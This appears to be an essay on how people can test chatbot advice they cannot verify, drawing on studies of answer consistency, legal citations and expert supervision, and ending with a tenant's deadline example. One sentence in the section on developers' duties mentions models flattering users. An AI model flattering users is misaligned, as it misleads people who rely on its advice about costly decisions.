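A user who cannot check an answer can reword the question and see whether the answer changes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from 53 members of a graduate computer science class, who put difficult science questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Class members wrote their own prompts, but on 28% of the questions the model was consistently wrong for everyone who tried. These error rates are out of date, because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models make fewer mistakes on such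 questions. The result still suggests that a changed answer is a useful warning, but that getting the same answer again is little reassurance.

A stricter version is to ask about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. A system that accepts both must be wrong about one. In Gorbett's tests of written answers, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the set of claims. The check missed the rest because it looked for claims on which both models contradicted themselves, and at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected its opposite.

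To check a citation, a user has to open the source and read the cited passage, which may be hard for a layperson to follow if it is a legal text. Of 5,140 laws and rulings that the models cited in the Colombian study, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but didn't support the claim, and 1.6% didn't exist. Confirming only that each one existed would have caught about 3% of the bad citations. The share of correct citations ranged from 23% to 90% across models.

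A user who cannot check a chatbot's advice can ask a human expert. Manrique and colleagues conclude that models need expert supervision for legal work. A professional can ask about facts the user didn't think to mention, and may be held responsible for bad advice. But professionals use chatbots too. In a 2023 UNESCO survey that the study cites, 40% of judges, lawyers and other judicial workers had used ChatGPT or a similar tool for work. A lawyer who only passes on a chatbot's answer gives the client no independent check, so the client can reasonably ask how the lawyer reached the advice.

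Expert help is most worth paying for when a mistake would be costly or impossible to undo. Such mistakes may be common. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey in which 19% of 2,000 US adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a platform for professional services that has an interest in the result. The woman with the headache would do better to ring a nurse, because most of the other checks would waste her time.

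### Who should do the weighing?

One objection to all this is that it asks too much of users. They need some expertise to tell whether a legal article supports a claim, or whether a test resembles their own question. People who get no feedback don't learn which systems to trust, and Zonca's participants made little use of accuracy figures even when they had them. Developers, by contrast, can measure a model's errors over thousands of questions and change how it behaves. If users must protect themselves, the burden will fall hardest on those who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford an adviser. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that naive users are only part of the problem, and that better models alone won't solve it. Society also needs institutions in which people can demand reasons and somebody takes responsibility for errors.

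Developers can't do the whole job either, because they don't know what a user left out of a question or how much a mistake would harm that person. They also can't settle questions of value. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people three AI advisers on dilemmas such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. The most popular choice, at 40%, was the adviser that argued from the participant's own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. Some people apparently wanted help thinking a decision through more than they wanted a verdict, and no company could work out how much weight they should give such advice.

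Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the task. Developers should be responsible for what only they can measure or change, such as how often a model is wrong on each subject, whether it flatters users and whether it asks for missing facts. Users have to supply the facts and decide what is at stake. That leaves the specialised claims that users can't check and that developers have an interest in presenting favourably. Goldman ends by asking what kinds of intermediaries could help novices to trust experts with good reason. A consumer organisation could do this by regularly testing chatbots on tenancy law or pensions and publishing the results by subject.

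### A tenant's deadline

Suppose a tenant receives a letter ending her tenancy. She wants to object but doesn't know how long she has, so she asks a chatbot for the deadline, without mentioning that she hopes it is a month. The chatbot replies that she has 30 days and cites an article of the housing law.

The explanation is clear, but a wrong one would probably be just as clear. The chatbot has helped her with recipes and job applications, but she can't infer much from that about its knowledge of housing law. She asks a second chatbot, which also says 30 days. If each is right about 90% of such questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, there is about a 5% chance that both are wrong. Perhaps half of those errors would be harmless, because the true deadline is later. If missing the deadline would cost her £6,000 in moving expenses and higher rent, her expected loss from relying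 on the chatbots is about £155.

Then she opens the cited article. It is real, but it covers rent increases and gives no deadline for objecting to the end of a tenancy. The 30-day deadline could still be correct, but she has lost her best evidence for it, and both chatbots may have confused the same two rules. Half an hour with a housing adviser costs £80. That was already less than her expected loss, and it is now clearly worth paying.

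The doubt also affects when she should go. If she trusted the 30-day deadline, she could wait for a convenient appointment next week. Since the real one might be much shorter, she books the first available appointment and takes the letter with her.
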